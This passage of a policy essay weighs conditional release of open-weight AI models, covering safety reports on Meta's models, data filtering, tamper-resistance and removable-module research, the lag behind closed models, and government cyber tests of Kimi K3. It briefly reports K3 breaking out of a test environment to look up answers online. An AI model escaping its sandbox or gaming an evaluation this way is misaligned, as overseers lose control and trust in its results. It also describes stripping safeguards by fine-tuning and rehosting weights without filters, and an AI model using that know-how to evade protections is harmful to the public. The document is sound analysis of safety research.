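Meta's releases in 2026 are a harder test of the method, because the company had already found a possible danger in a closely related model. It first offered Muse Spark as a closed model. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risks acceptable for use within Meta AI, its assistant, but that judgment depended on safeguards. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a version for harder problems, says that tests without safeguards "could not rule out" high risk in chemistry and biology for either that version or the original. With safeguards, Meta put the risk at moderate or lower.

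For an open release, the finding without safeguards matters most. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* explains that "high risk" in Meta's framework is a level of capability. Failing to rule out that level does not mean that Muse Spark had reached it, but Meta could not then have made OpenAI's argument about gpt-oss for the original model.

In August, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on consumer hardware. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) says the company distilled it from Muse Spark. A distilled model usually has only part of the larger model's ability, but a developer has to measure how much of the biological knowledge remains. NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, lists catastrophic risk among the subjects of its safety evaluations and warns that testing cannot cover every use.

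Muse Spark Open, the much larger model that Meta says met its release thresholds, followed on October 15. It may differ from the original Muse Spark in important ways, for example because Meta removed more biology from its training data. Or later tests may have answered questions that earlier ones could not. Readers of the announcement cannot tell which is right. Tests of a maliciously trained version, like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, would be the most direct evidence.

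Meta has kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). Publishing one model and holding back a better one fits conditional openness, but a company might also do this to protect its most valuable product. Outsiders could distinguish between these motives only if Meta published its thresholds and test results.

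### Anthropic's absence

Anthropic supports open release of less capable models, but it does not appear to have released the weights of any language model, so it has never had to show publicly that one of its models was safe to download. Some of its older models might pass such a test, since Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, was the first it released under its stricter biological safeguards. Conditional openness allows a company to publish a model below the threshold but does not require it to, and Anthropic may have commercial reasons not to. As Axios pointed out, Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models. Both have nevertheless published weights.

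## Whether a model above the line could be made safe to release

OpenAI could publish gpt-oss because its tests put the model below the High threshold. The developer of a model above a threshold needs to know whether it must keep the weights private permanently or may publish them after adding safeguards that still work once anyone can change the model.

Open-source developers care about this difference because a demand for safeguards gives them something to work towards, while under a permanent stop they can only wait for the threshold to rise. But if no such safeguards exist for open-weight models, the demand is a de facto ban, because open-weight developers cannot comply with it even though it forbids nothing by name. Closed developers could meet the same demand with filters and monitoring.

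An imperfect safeguard can still be useful. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's protections, so developers can only hope to make this burdensome. A sensible standard would therefore be whether restoring a dangerous ability to a released model is as hard for a criminal as getting the same help elsewhere. If it is, the release adds little risk.

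Some of the most promising safeguards go in at the start of training, so a developer who finds a problem at the end may have to retrain the model from scratch. Few small teams could afford that, so they would need to know the rule before they began.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in its weights. Another approach is to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by AISI and the research group EleutherAI. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, and for some of the models they removed biology that might be relevant to weapons from the training data.

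A program first checked each document against a list of technical terms. More than 90 per cent passed and went straight into the training data. A small language model could then classify the rest, which took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped this second check and removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the total.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology. A model can do well on such tests without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a version that hid the alternative answers, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. Filtering did not lower their scores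 in unrelated subjects.

The protection also withstood more fine-tuning than earlier kinds. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The filtered models still knew much less than the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, so a business that adapts a filtered model for ordinary work is unlikely to undo the protection by accident.

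O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much resistance in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or less than $70 at $2 per chip-hour. They expect good training data to be harder to get, since the harmless documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. That expense might stop a lone criminal, but not the attacker OpenAI assumed in its gpt-oss tests, who had at least $1 million.

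A filtered model can also use hazardous information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model. But experts are better than novices at finding such material, and Casper and colleagues know of no test of whether a large model without the knowledge can search as well as one with it.

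Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) have since challenged the finding about resistance. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they report that the filtered model's advantage could vanish or reverse for reasons unrelated to its training data, and conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance. Their experiments were small, with three short runs per setting, and some of the gap remained on questions the models had not trained on. Even so, a developer can no longer rely on the missing data alone to guarantee that recovery will be slow.

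More precise filtering may help. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from stray phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew.

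O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as abusiveness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A developer may also be unable to remove the skills needed to attack computer systems while keeping those needed to defend them, because the two overlap so much. A filtered model could therefore be below a biology threshold and still above a cyber threshold.

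Filtering out knowledge also does little about loss of control, which depends partly on a model's tendencies. Developers can influence these by adding training text. The forum explainer *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* describes an experiment in which extra training documents about well-behaved AI cut a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent. The effect weakened but persisted through ordinary later training. It would be harder for the effect to survive if a user deliberately trained the model to misbehave.

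### Training that resists later changes

Other researchers try to protect a model that already has the knowledge by training it so that later harmful training fails. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen such methods into two strategies. Some are meant to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but are meant to damage its general abilities in the process, so that it complies with the attacker's harmful requests but is useless for them.

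They applied six of the methods to four open-weight models and then trained the protected models on harmful examples. They measured how fully each model answered harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how well it did on ordinary tasks. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37. One method kept harmfulness low on one of the four models, and in some runs the model became harmful only as it lost general ability. In most cases, however, the protection delayed the rise in harmfulness but did not prevent it.

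Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test for such protections, and used it on 21 open-weight models, five of them with extra protection. For each model, they looked for the most harmful altered version that lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. For every model, that version scored above 0.74 on the same scale of harmfulness. Both studies measured willingness to answer, so they are strong evidence about refusals but weaker evidence about models that never learned the dangerous material.

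People who invent these methods often report that the methods withstand thousands of harmful training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, other teams have confirmed resistance to only several hundred training steps at best. A rule that accepted such safeguards would therefore need outside testers. In CTC Sentinel (2026), Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, calls for such testing before any open release. His group asked 27 models for help with terrorism. Two of them, which third parties had stripped of their safety training and put on public download sites, complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests.

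### Modules that a developer can remove

The modular training that Amodei called promising is GRAM, a method that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The model has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. It learns from ordinary text in the usual way, but when it trains on virology papers, for example, much of the learning goes into the virology module. The developer can later delete that module, which removes most of the specialised knowledge.

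In their most realistic experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. They measured how well each version predicted text on each subject. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on its subject, and general performance hardly changed. A developer can switch each of the four modules on or off, so one training run produces 16 possible models, while filtering the training data would need a separate run for each.

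GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing, which matters because nobody can label the whole internet correctly. When half the training text had no labels, a filtered model predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through training. A GRAM model did as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through. Some of this performance comes from general skill with language, so the percentages do not measure how much dangerous knowledge was left.

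Roland and colleagues tested whether the deleted knowledge would come back by training the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, but the test used only a six-hundredth as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues say the test represents a limited adversary, and they expect that more data or computing power would recover some of the knowledge.

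Researchers have tested GRAM on models of up to 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. They also do not know how GRAM would interact with the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. It adds that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an earlier study of removable knowledge, warned that models with dangerous knowledge removed would probably still be able to use such information if a user supplied it.

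A more distant worry is that a model could work out the missing knowledge for itself. The forum post *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* raises this possibility, and Casper and colleagues say it is unknown whether models can acquire dangerous abilities from harmless text. If they can, deleting a module would offer the least protection in the most capable models.

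For an open release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules and publish the rest. It could still offer the complete model to vetted laboratories as a closed service. AE Studio wants the United States to build the world's most capable open-weight model in this way. It says in its newsletter that the protection held when attackers tried to train the knowledge back in, but does not mention how limited those attackers were.

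### Whether "nothing can fix this"

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in open-weight safety. Ten concern what to leave out of training data, how to make models resist modification and how to test whether they do. The other six concern gradual release and tracing models afterwards. Some of the 16 are very basic, such as whether developers can make models resist modification enough to hinder misuse at all.

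Companies that filter their training data seldom say what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result, so it is hard to tell why filtering achieved little for gpt-oss and much more in *Deep Ignorance*.

Zvi Mowshowitz does not expect research to solve the problem. In a heading in his newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, he writes that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that "nothing can fix this". His main reason is that users can easily remove a model's restrictions and safety mechanisms. The results of Zloczower and Hossain and their colleagues support this argument when the safeguard is training the model to refuse requests. The argument applies less well to filtering and GRAM, which leave no restriction to remove, so an attacker has to teach the model something it does not know.

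However, these methods make a model safer by making it less capable. A model that knows little virology may be below the biology threshold, so publishing it would not contradict what Mowshowitz says about models that remain above it. The methods' practical value depends on how useful a frontier model remains after the dangerous capability is removed. In biology, it might remain almost as useful, at least to people who are not biologists. But in hacking and automated AI research, the danger comes largely from the same programming and reasoning skills that customers pay for, and nobody has shown how to remove the danger while keeping those skills.

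The present evidence therefore supports his claim best for those two dangers. The claim goes beyond the evidence as a prediction about every future method, because the encouraging experiments have all used small models, and their results may or may not hold for larger ones.

### Deep access for researchers without release

Some benefits of openness do not require publishing the weights. Mowshowitz relays a suggestion from Neil Chowdhury that developers let researchers study a model's internals without putting the weights online. Mowshowitz accepts that the weights could still leak but thinks this can be a better trade-off, as long as developers do not hand out download links, as Meta did with the first LLaMA.

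This would keep much of the value for safety research, because researchers could still study what happens inside a model and independently check the developer's claims. Users would lose the privacy, control and price competition that come from having a copy, and the developer would still decide who could study the model and how.

Casper and colleagues discuss technical arrangements that would give users somewhat more access. A developer could let people run part of a model on their own computers and keep the rest on its servers. Some versions also hide the user's data from the developer. Splitting a model this way is slow because the two parts must keep exchanging messages, and nobody knows how well the hidden part would resist copying at frontier scale. Another option is to publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing systems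 can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest open-weight ones. Casper and colleagues treat these arrangements as steps before full release, during which a developer can watch for unexpected uses.

### Defences outside the model

Society can also make a given model less dangerous by defending itself better. Like a closed model's safeguards, these defences allow more capable models to stay under the threshold, but they still work after someone downloads the weights. They also reduce the danger from models that people have already downloaded.

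In biology, a common proposal is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Many companies that make DNA for laboratories check whether an order matches a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. A language model cannot supply the DNA, so thorough screening would make its advice less useful to a criminal. Nearly all suppliers would have to take part, and governments could require this without restricting any AI model.

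In computer security, defenders can use a closed model before attackers get a similar open one. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic gave access to its Mythos model to Glasswing, a coalition of critical infrastructure companies. In his July 2026 newsletter, Mowshowitz expects open-weight models to reach Mythos's level within a year. He thinks the world will have fixed some of the weaknesses by then and will suffer the consequences of the rest. He also welcomed an alliance that Nvidia and other American companies launched to build tools for defenders.

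Companies that host open-weight models could provide another defence. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people rent access to them, and the host can monitor requests and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model does. Hadley wants legal duties to extend to these hosts. Those duties would not cover groups with their own hardware, and would cover fewer users as computing became cheaper.

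Mowshowitz doubts that preparing for a few specific threats will be enough once models are sufficiently advanced. His objection is strongest for systems that could invent new kinds of attack, since DNA screening and software patches work against known dangers. Defences can also weaken when funding ends or suppliers stop cooperating. A regulator could then lower the capability limit for new models, but could not recall those already released.

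## How long the permission lasts: the lag behind closed models and the case of Kimi K3

If the threshold stays fixed, the best open-weight models will eventually reach it. Someone who approves of today's open-weight models may therefore be conceding very little, because the next ones could cross the threshold within months. Closed models have usually reached each capability level first, so we can use them to estimate when open-weight models will cross it.

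### The expiry date

Suppose that closed models crossed a threshold on date D and that the best open-weight models lag behind them by L months. Developers may then publish their best open-weight models until:

D + L

Weaker models stay acceptable after that date. What ends is the permission for open-weight developers to release their strongest work.

In biology, D could be May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Anthropic did this as a precaution because it could no longer be confident that the model was below the line, so the model may not have crossed it. There is no good figure for L either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, finds it worrying that open-weight models get no standard tests for biological risk. If L was the same as in hacking that year (6 to 10 months), the permission ended between November 2025 and March 2026.

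For hacking, a natural choice of D is April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. AISI counts that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, the permission would end between August 7 and November 7, 2026. On July 27, Amodei called harmless open-weight models a public good. If a regulator had set the cyber threshold at Mythos Preview's level, the best open-weight models would have had between 11 days and a little over three months of permission left on that date. Anthropic has not proposed that threshold, and its policy has none for cyber.

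| Possible threshold | When a closed model reached it | Lag assumed | Permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, by Anthropic's precaution | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 6 to 10 months | November 2025 to March 2026 |
| Biology, by OpenAI's precaution | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 to 10 months | February to June 2026 |
| Hacking at Mythos Preview's level | April 2026 | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
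| Hacking at OpenAI's Critical level | Astra, by September 1, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | January to April 2027 |

Better defences would postpone these dates by raising the threshold. Suppose AI improves at a steady rate and defences raise the threshold at a fraction r of that rate. The permission then ends at:

D + L / (1 − r)

With a six-month lag and defences improving half as fast as AI, the permission would last 12 months after D instead of six. If defences kept pace with AI, it would never end. The relative speed of defence, r, is hard to estimate, but it is probably lower in biology, where defence is slower, than in software.

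### How AISI measured the lag

AISI gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A data analyst with little security experience could manage the 18 easiest tasks, while the eight hardest would normally require someone with at least ten years in the field. For each open-weight model, AISI then looked for closed models that had done about as well and counted the months between the release dates.

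GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as two closed models from February, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Import AI 465*, Clark puts the gap to Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro roughly matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The earlier figure of 6 to 10 months comes from AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

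The lag was longer in The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and involves about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, outside AISI's headline range.

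AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck is weak at hacking or at following a long plan. But an attacker needs to do both, and OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical refer to whole attacks. The longer lag on the simulated attacks is therefore probably the better guide to when an open-weight model will cross such a threshold.

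The lag may also be shorter than AISI found. Its testers did not adapt the open-weight models to get the most out of them, as a determined attacker would. And AISI warns that its results do not predict how quickly open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

Other estimates cover a similar range. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Kimi K3 had reduced the general lag to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine. Mowshowitz thought the lag was at least four months and most likely six. He expected K3 to do worse in ordinary use than on benchmarks, partly because Moonshot had run every benchmark at maximum effort. He also cited Greenblatt's estimate that K3 was about eight months behind in the quality of its initial training. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index to compare closed models with GLM-5.3,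 the successor to GLM-5.2.

On any of these estimates, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview before the end of 2026, so the differences between them matter less than they might seem to. Counting from Mythos Preview, the permission would end in early July with a three-month lag and in early December with an eight-month lag.

### What the British and American governments found in Kimi K3

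Moonshot's models had been further behind the year before. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. On one set of hacking tasks, K2 Thinking scored 50.5 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent for Opus 4, which was by then more than five months old.

On July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI released a preliminary assessment of the model (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of exploiting flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model earns partial credit for crashing the program or gaining access to its memory, and full credit for making it run any code the attacker chooses. K3 never earned full credit. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

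K3 came closer in The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models that were already public had also done this, the best of them in seven of ten.

One success in ten is a very rough measurement, and the true rate could be anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, someone who made 22 independent attempts would have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. AISI calculated that a full run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so 22 runs at that price would cost less than $1,900. K3 costs less per token than Opus.

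Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which has no defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route its designers put there on purpose. The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone gives it access to the network and tells it to attack.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. This reflects badly on the service Moonshot runs but matters little for the open release.

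The assessment has other limits. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the testers ran only some of their evaluations, and they based K3's overall cyber rating on the V8 test alone. They did not report results for a version with extra training in hacking, like the one OpenAI made of gpt-oss, and they did not test biology.

The security company Irregular later tested K3 on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly tested model had solved one at the end of 2025, and closed models first did so in early 2026. This puts K3 roughly four to six months behind closed models. K3 solved none of a harder set of tasks that ask models to find new flaws in real targets.

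### The biology line that nobody checked

By the arithmetic above, K3 came out after the permission in biology had ended, or at least after the date when a cautious developer would have wanted proof that the model was safe. The public evidence does not settle whether K3 is above or below the dangerous-capability threshold.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 on multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. K3 got 88.9 per cent right, but GPT-4o got 85.0 per cent, and OpenAI had released GPT-4o a year before Anthropic took its precautions with Opus 4. The test is therefore too easy to separate models near the threshold.

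Results on two harder tests give some cause for concern, although neither test measures whether a novice could use the model to make a weapon. In November 2025, K2 Thinking had already beaten Opus 4 on a set of graduate-level science questions, by 83.8 to 78.8 per cent. Mowshowitz reports that K3 did better than Opus and GPT-5.5 on an OpenAI test of judgement in computational biology, where no earlier open-weight model had come close.

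Agarwal's audit also shows how safeguards disappear on release. Moonshot's own service returned empty answers to 93 per cent of the biology questions, which Agarwal attributes to a filter placed in front of the model. Another company's servers ran the official weights without that filter.

A model can therefore cross a threshold without anyone noticing. Anthropic and OpenAI each learned that their models might be near the biology threshold because they had committed to testing for it. An open-weight developer without such a commitment can publish an equally capable model, and outsiders can start testing how dangerous it is only after the release.

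### The models that followed K3

K3 was weaker at hacking than its general ability would suggest. The Decoder suggests this may be because Moonshot trained K3 largely on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about hacking for K3 to learn. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also delay hacking skills in open-weight models trained on their outputs, but only until an open-weight developer learns to teach those skills without such outputs.

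The weakness did not last long. In October Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the weights by November 4. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company had removed hacking material from the training data and practice exercises while keeping general programming. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, and a version without the cuts scored 90.5. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that K3 had scored 33.3 on the same test. The cuts thus removed about a sixth of the improvement since July, and the rest came without deliberate training in hacking.

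Moonshot said it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin takes that frontier to mean the limit of what freely available models can do. On that reading, K3.1 Pro complied and the uncut version would not have, because DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash had scored 85.7 per cent. The rule is a real restriction, and a Chinese company adopted it voluntarily. But a developer who follows it can keep releasing stronger models as long as someone else releases equally capable ones first, so the rule sets no time limit on the permission.

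China's government may set a firmer limit. AsiaOne reports that in October the government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws.

One open-weight model, GLM-5.3, may already have reached the level of Mythos Preview. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) repeats his judgement from a few weeks earlier that it crosses that threshold "by all measures". The weights had then been available for more than a month, which puts their release around late August or September, within the range AISI's lag implied.

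Epoch's index suggests that GLM-5.3 had not quite reached the level of Mythos Preview. Barry found that it scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Counting back from September gives February or March, shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A regulator who had set the line at that level would have needed a more precise test than either of these to decide whether Z.AI could publish the model. But a difference of a month or two hardly matters when estimating how long the permission lasts.

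### Whether the releases have caused harm

There appears to be no documented case of a large-scale attack that depended on the downloaded weights of K3 or GLM-5.3. Before K3's weights came out, Mowshowitz estimated a 10 per cent chance that people would regret the release and a 2 per cent chance that it would be a rather serious mistake. He thought the most likely result was a modest rise in ordinary trouble.

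A month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and he argued that people who had warned of disaster were on course to be wrong. Reports of critical flaws in widely used software such as GitLab then came in a wave that some people called Black October, and a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed. In his October 30 article, Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

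It is hard to tell from these events what open weights contributed. Defenders report flaws to get them fixed, so a rise in reports can mean that defence is working. Closed models can find flaws too. Thieves were robbing cryptocurrency exchanges long before these models existed, which is why Lambert considers the industry a poor indicator.

Lambert describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. He points out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page. According to Constantin, K3 itself broke out of a test environment in August to look for the answers online.

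A few quiet months should change a careful person's estimate only slightly. Suppose someone starts with Mowshowitz's 10 per cent, and thinks that if the release was a mistake there was a 30 per cent chance of seeing the harm by now. If no harm has appeared, the estimate falls to:

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7 per cent

David Manheim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought K3 would very likely enable huge problems, but not quickly, because AI develops much faster than people carry out plans. But if a year passes and Mythos-level open-weight models have caused nothing worse than costly repairs, that would be a good argument for a higher cyber threshold. The permission would then last until about early 2027, when the best open-weight models might reach the level of Astra.

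### When a test amounts to a ban

Critics say the mandatory safety testing Anthropic wants would be a de facto ban on open-weight models. The blogger dsebastien, in *Anthropic's position on open weights models (2026)*, calls it "technically true" that the company has never advocated a ban. But he says each of its demands leaves less room for open models, which would have to pass testing before release.

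The permission's expiry date makes the objection stronger. After D + L, the best open-weight models can do what the threshold is meant to prevent, and their developers have no reliable safeguard to add. Every leading open-weight model would then fail a serious test, and so would its successors.

Mowshowitz, who wants powerful weights kept private, applies the same term to the abandoned White House plan to make American hosts of Chinese models guarantee that the models are secure. He also calls the plan stupid, because it would drive customers elsewhere and achieve nothing. No host can honestly guarantee that even a weak model is secure, so the plan would have excluded harmless models along with dangerous ones, while a capability test would allow the harmless ones.

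Whether the test would also let through any of the best open-weight models depends on the kind of danger. In biology, leaving virology out of the training data might be enough for a model to pass. Moonshot tried the equivalent for hacking, but K3.1 Pro still scored far above K3. A test with a strict cyber threshold would therefore come close to banning open-weight models that are very good at programming, which is what many people want them for.

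The mandate would not be a ban for most developers. Forward Future's *The refusal nobody tests for* criticises Anthropic's refusals but points out that, with an exemption for less capable models from startups and universities, the mandate would not affect most of its readers. It would affect only the few companies trying to match frontier models and publish the result.

It would also be unfair to accuse every supporter of the conditional position of hiding that their support could end. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House before joining OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that frontier AI might one day be too dangerous to release openly, and that this would be a sad day. In July 2026, in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he said that the day was approaching but had not come. He sincerely supported open weights in the meantime. Even so, a company that had built its business on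 publishing the best open-weight models would have benefited from that support for two years and would now need another plan.

### What stays free

The concession is more useful to people who do not need the best model. A release cannot be undone, which is the main reason to fear a dangerous one, but this also protects users of a safe model. If governments tightened the rules, everyone with a copy of K3 could still run it. Developers could also keep releasing new models below the threshold. These would get smaller and cheaper as training methods improved, so a laptop might later run a model with abilities that now require a rack of expensive chips.

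But the permitted models would fall further and further behind. Once the best open-weight models reach a fixed threshold, their lag is no longer L. At any later time t, it is:

t − D

If the cyber line stayed at the level of Mythos Preview, the best permitted open-weight models would be two years behind closed models by April 2028, instead of about half a year.

How much this matters depends on the work. Matt Bruenig, one of the users Mowshowitz quotes, found that K3 could carry out his research on US labour-board cases very well, though more slowly than Claude. A model that can do that job today will still be able to do it in 2028. The same goes for transcribing interviews, translating forms or sorting a hospital's records, where a better model adds little once the existing one is good enough. The permission lasts for these uses, which may well make up most of what people do with AI.

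The lag matters more to users who compete with someone who has a stronger model. A software company that relies on a two-year-old open-weight model may lose customers to rivals who rent the newest closed one. A security team is even worse off, because it may face attackers who have stolen access to a better model or downloaded one from a country that ignores the threshold. Such users would have to rent a closed model and accept its owner's terms.

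## Whether limited openness answers the fear of concentrated power

Some people who object to renting AI on its owner's terms expect a provider to overcharge them, read their files or cut them off. Conditional openness helps them because they want a good model that nobody can take away. Conditional openness does much less for those who expect a few companies or officials to outmatch everyone else in courts, markets and politics, because they want a model as good as the one those companies or officials have.

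### What models below the line protect

An open-weight model limits what closed companies can charge. Suppose a piece of work is worth v₁ to a customer when a closed model does it and v₂ when an open-weight model does it, and that running the open-weight model costs p₂. The customer will choose the closed model only if its price p₁ is low enough:

p₁ ≤ p₂ + (v₁ − v₂)

A closed model can cost more than an open one only if it does the job better, and if its work is worth $5 more, it can cost at most $5 more. This limit benefits even customers who never download an open model, because the closed company knows they could switch.

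Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that open weights are not free to use. Willison (2026) found that most of the seven companies selling access to Kimi K3 through one marketplace charged the same $3 per million input tokens. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model was about 15 per cent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90 per cent cheaper. Open-weight models therefore save much more on simple work than on work that needs a near-frontier model.

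Privacy is a clearer gain, partly because the safeguards on closed models can reduce it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions that the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the model's protections. A law firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not have to accept this retention.

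Open weights also make access more dependable. Three days after introducing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were public, customers could go to another host. But Moonshot kept some control, because its licence requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year, a rule that covers most of the hosts that people without their own hardware would use.

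Outsiders can also study open-weight models, which gives them knowledge that companies do not control. They mostly learn how such models work in general. A researcher who wants to know whether a particular closed model favours its owner's products, for example, still needs the owner's permission to look inside it.

### Whether influence depends on capability or on rank

The case against limited openness is that power comes from the most capable systems, which developers would withhold. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote about access to those systems in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, an essay in the Wall Street Journal on July 28 (Zuckerberg, 2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he asked whether superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, would be "restricted to a few institutions" or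 would empower everyone.

Two weeks later, he gave an example in a longer version, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win a bad case in court, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. A merely competent AI lawyer would not restore the balance against a superintelligent one.

In the trial example, influence depends on relative capability. But for a tenant who wants to know whether a lease is legal, it depends on absolute capability, because the tenant needs only a lawyer who gets the answer right, even if the landlord has a better one. Supporters of limited openness can cite many needs like the tenant's, and critics can cite many contests like the trial.

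Economists often describe contests with a formula that covers both situations. If one side's model has capability a and the other's has capability b, the first side's chance of winning is:

aᵏ / (aᵏ + bᵏ)

Here k measures how much a small advantage matters. If one side's model is 80 per cent as capable as the other's, that side wins 44 per cent of the time when k is 1, which many people could accept, and about 10 per cent of the time when k is 10.

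Under the formula, the kind of threshold also matters. Suppose the capability of closed models doubles every year. Two years after closed models crossed a fixed danger line, the best permitted open-weight model would be a quarter as capable as the best closed one. If k is 1, its user would win 20 per cent of contests, and fewer every year after that. Under a rule like Lambert's buffer, which keeps open-weight models six months behind, the figure would stay at 41 per cent. People who care about rank should therefore prefer the buffer, although it eventually allows the release of any capability, however dangerous. If k is 10, however, even a six-month lag would leave the user only a 3 per cent chance of winning.

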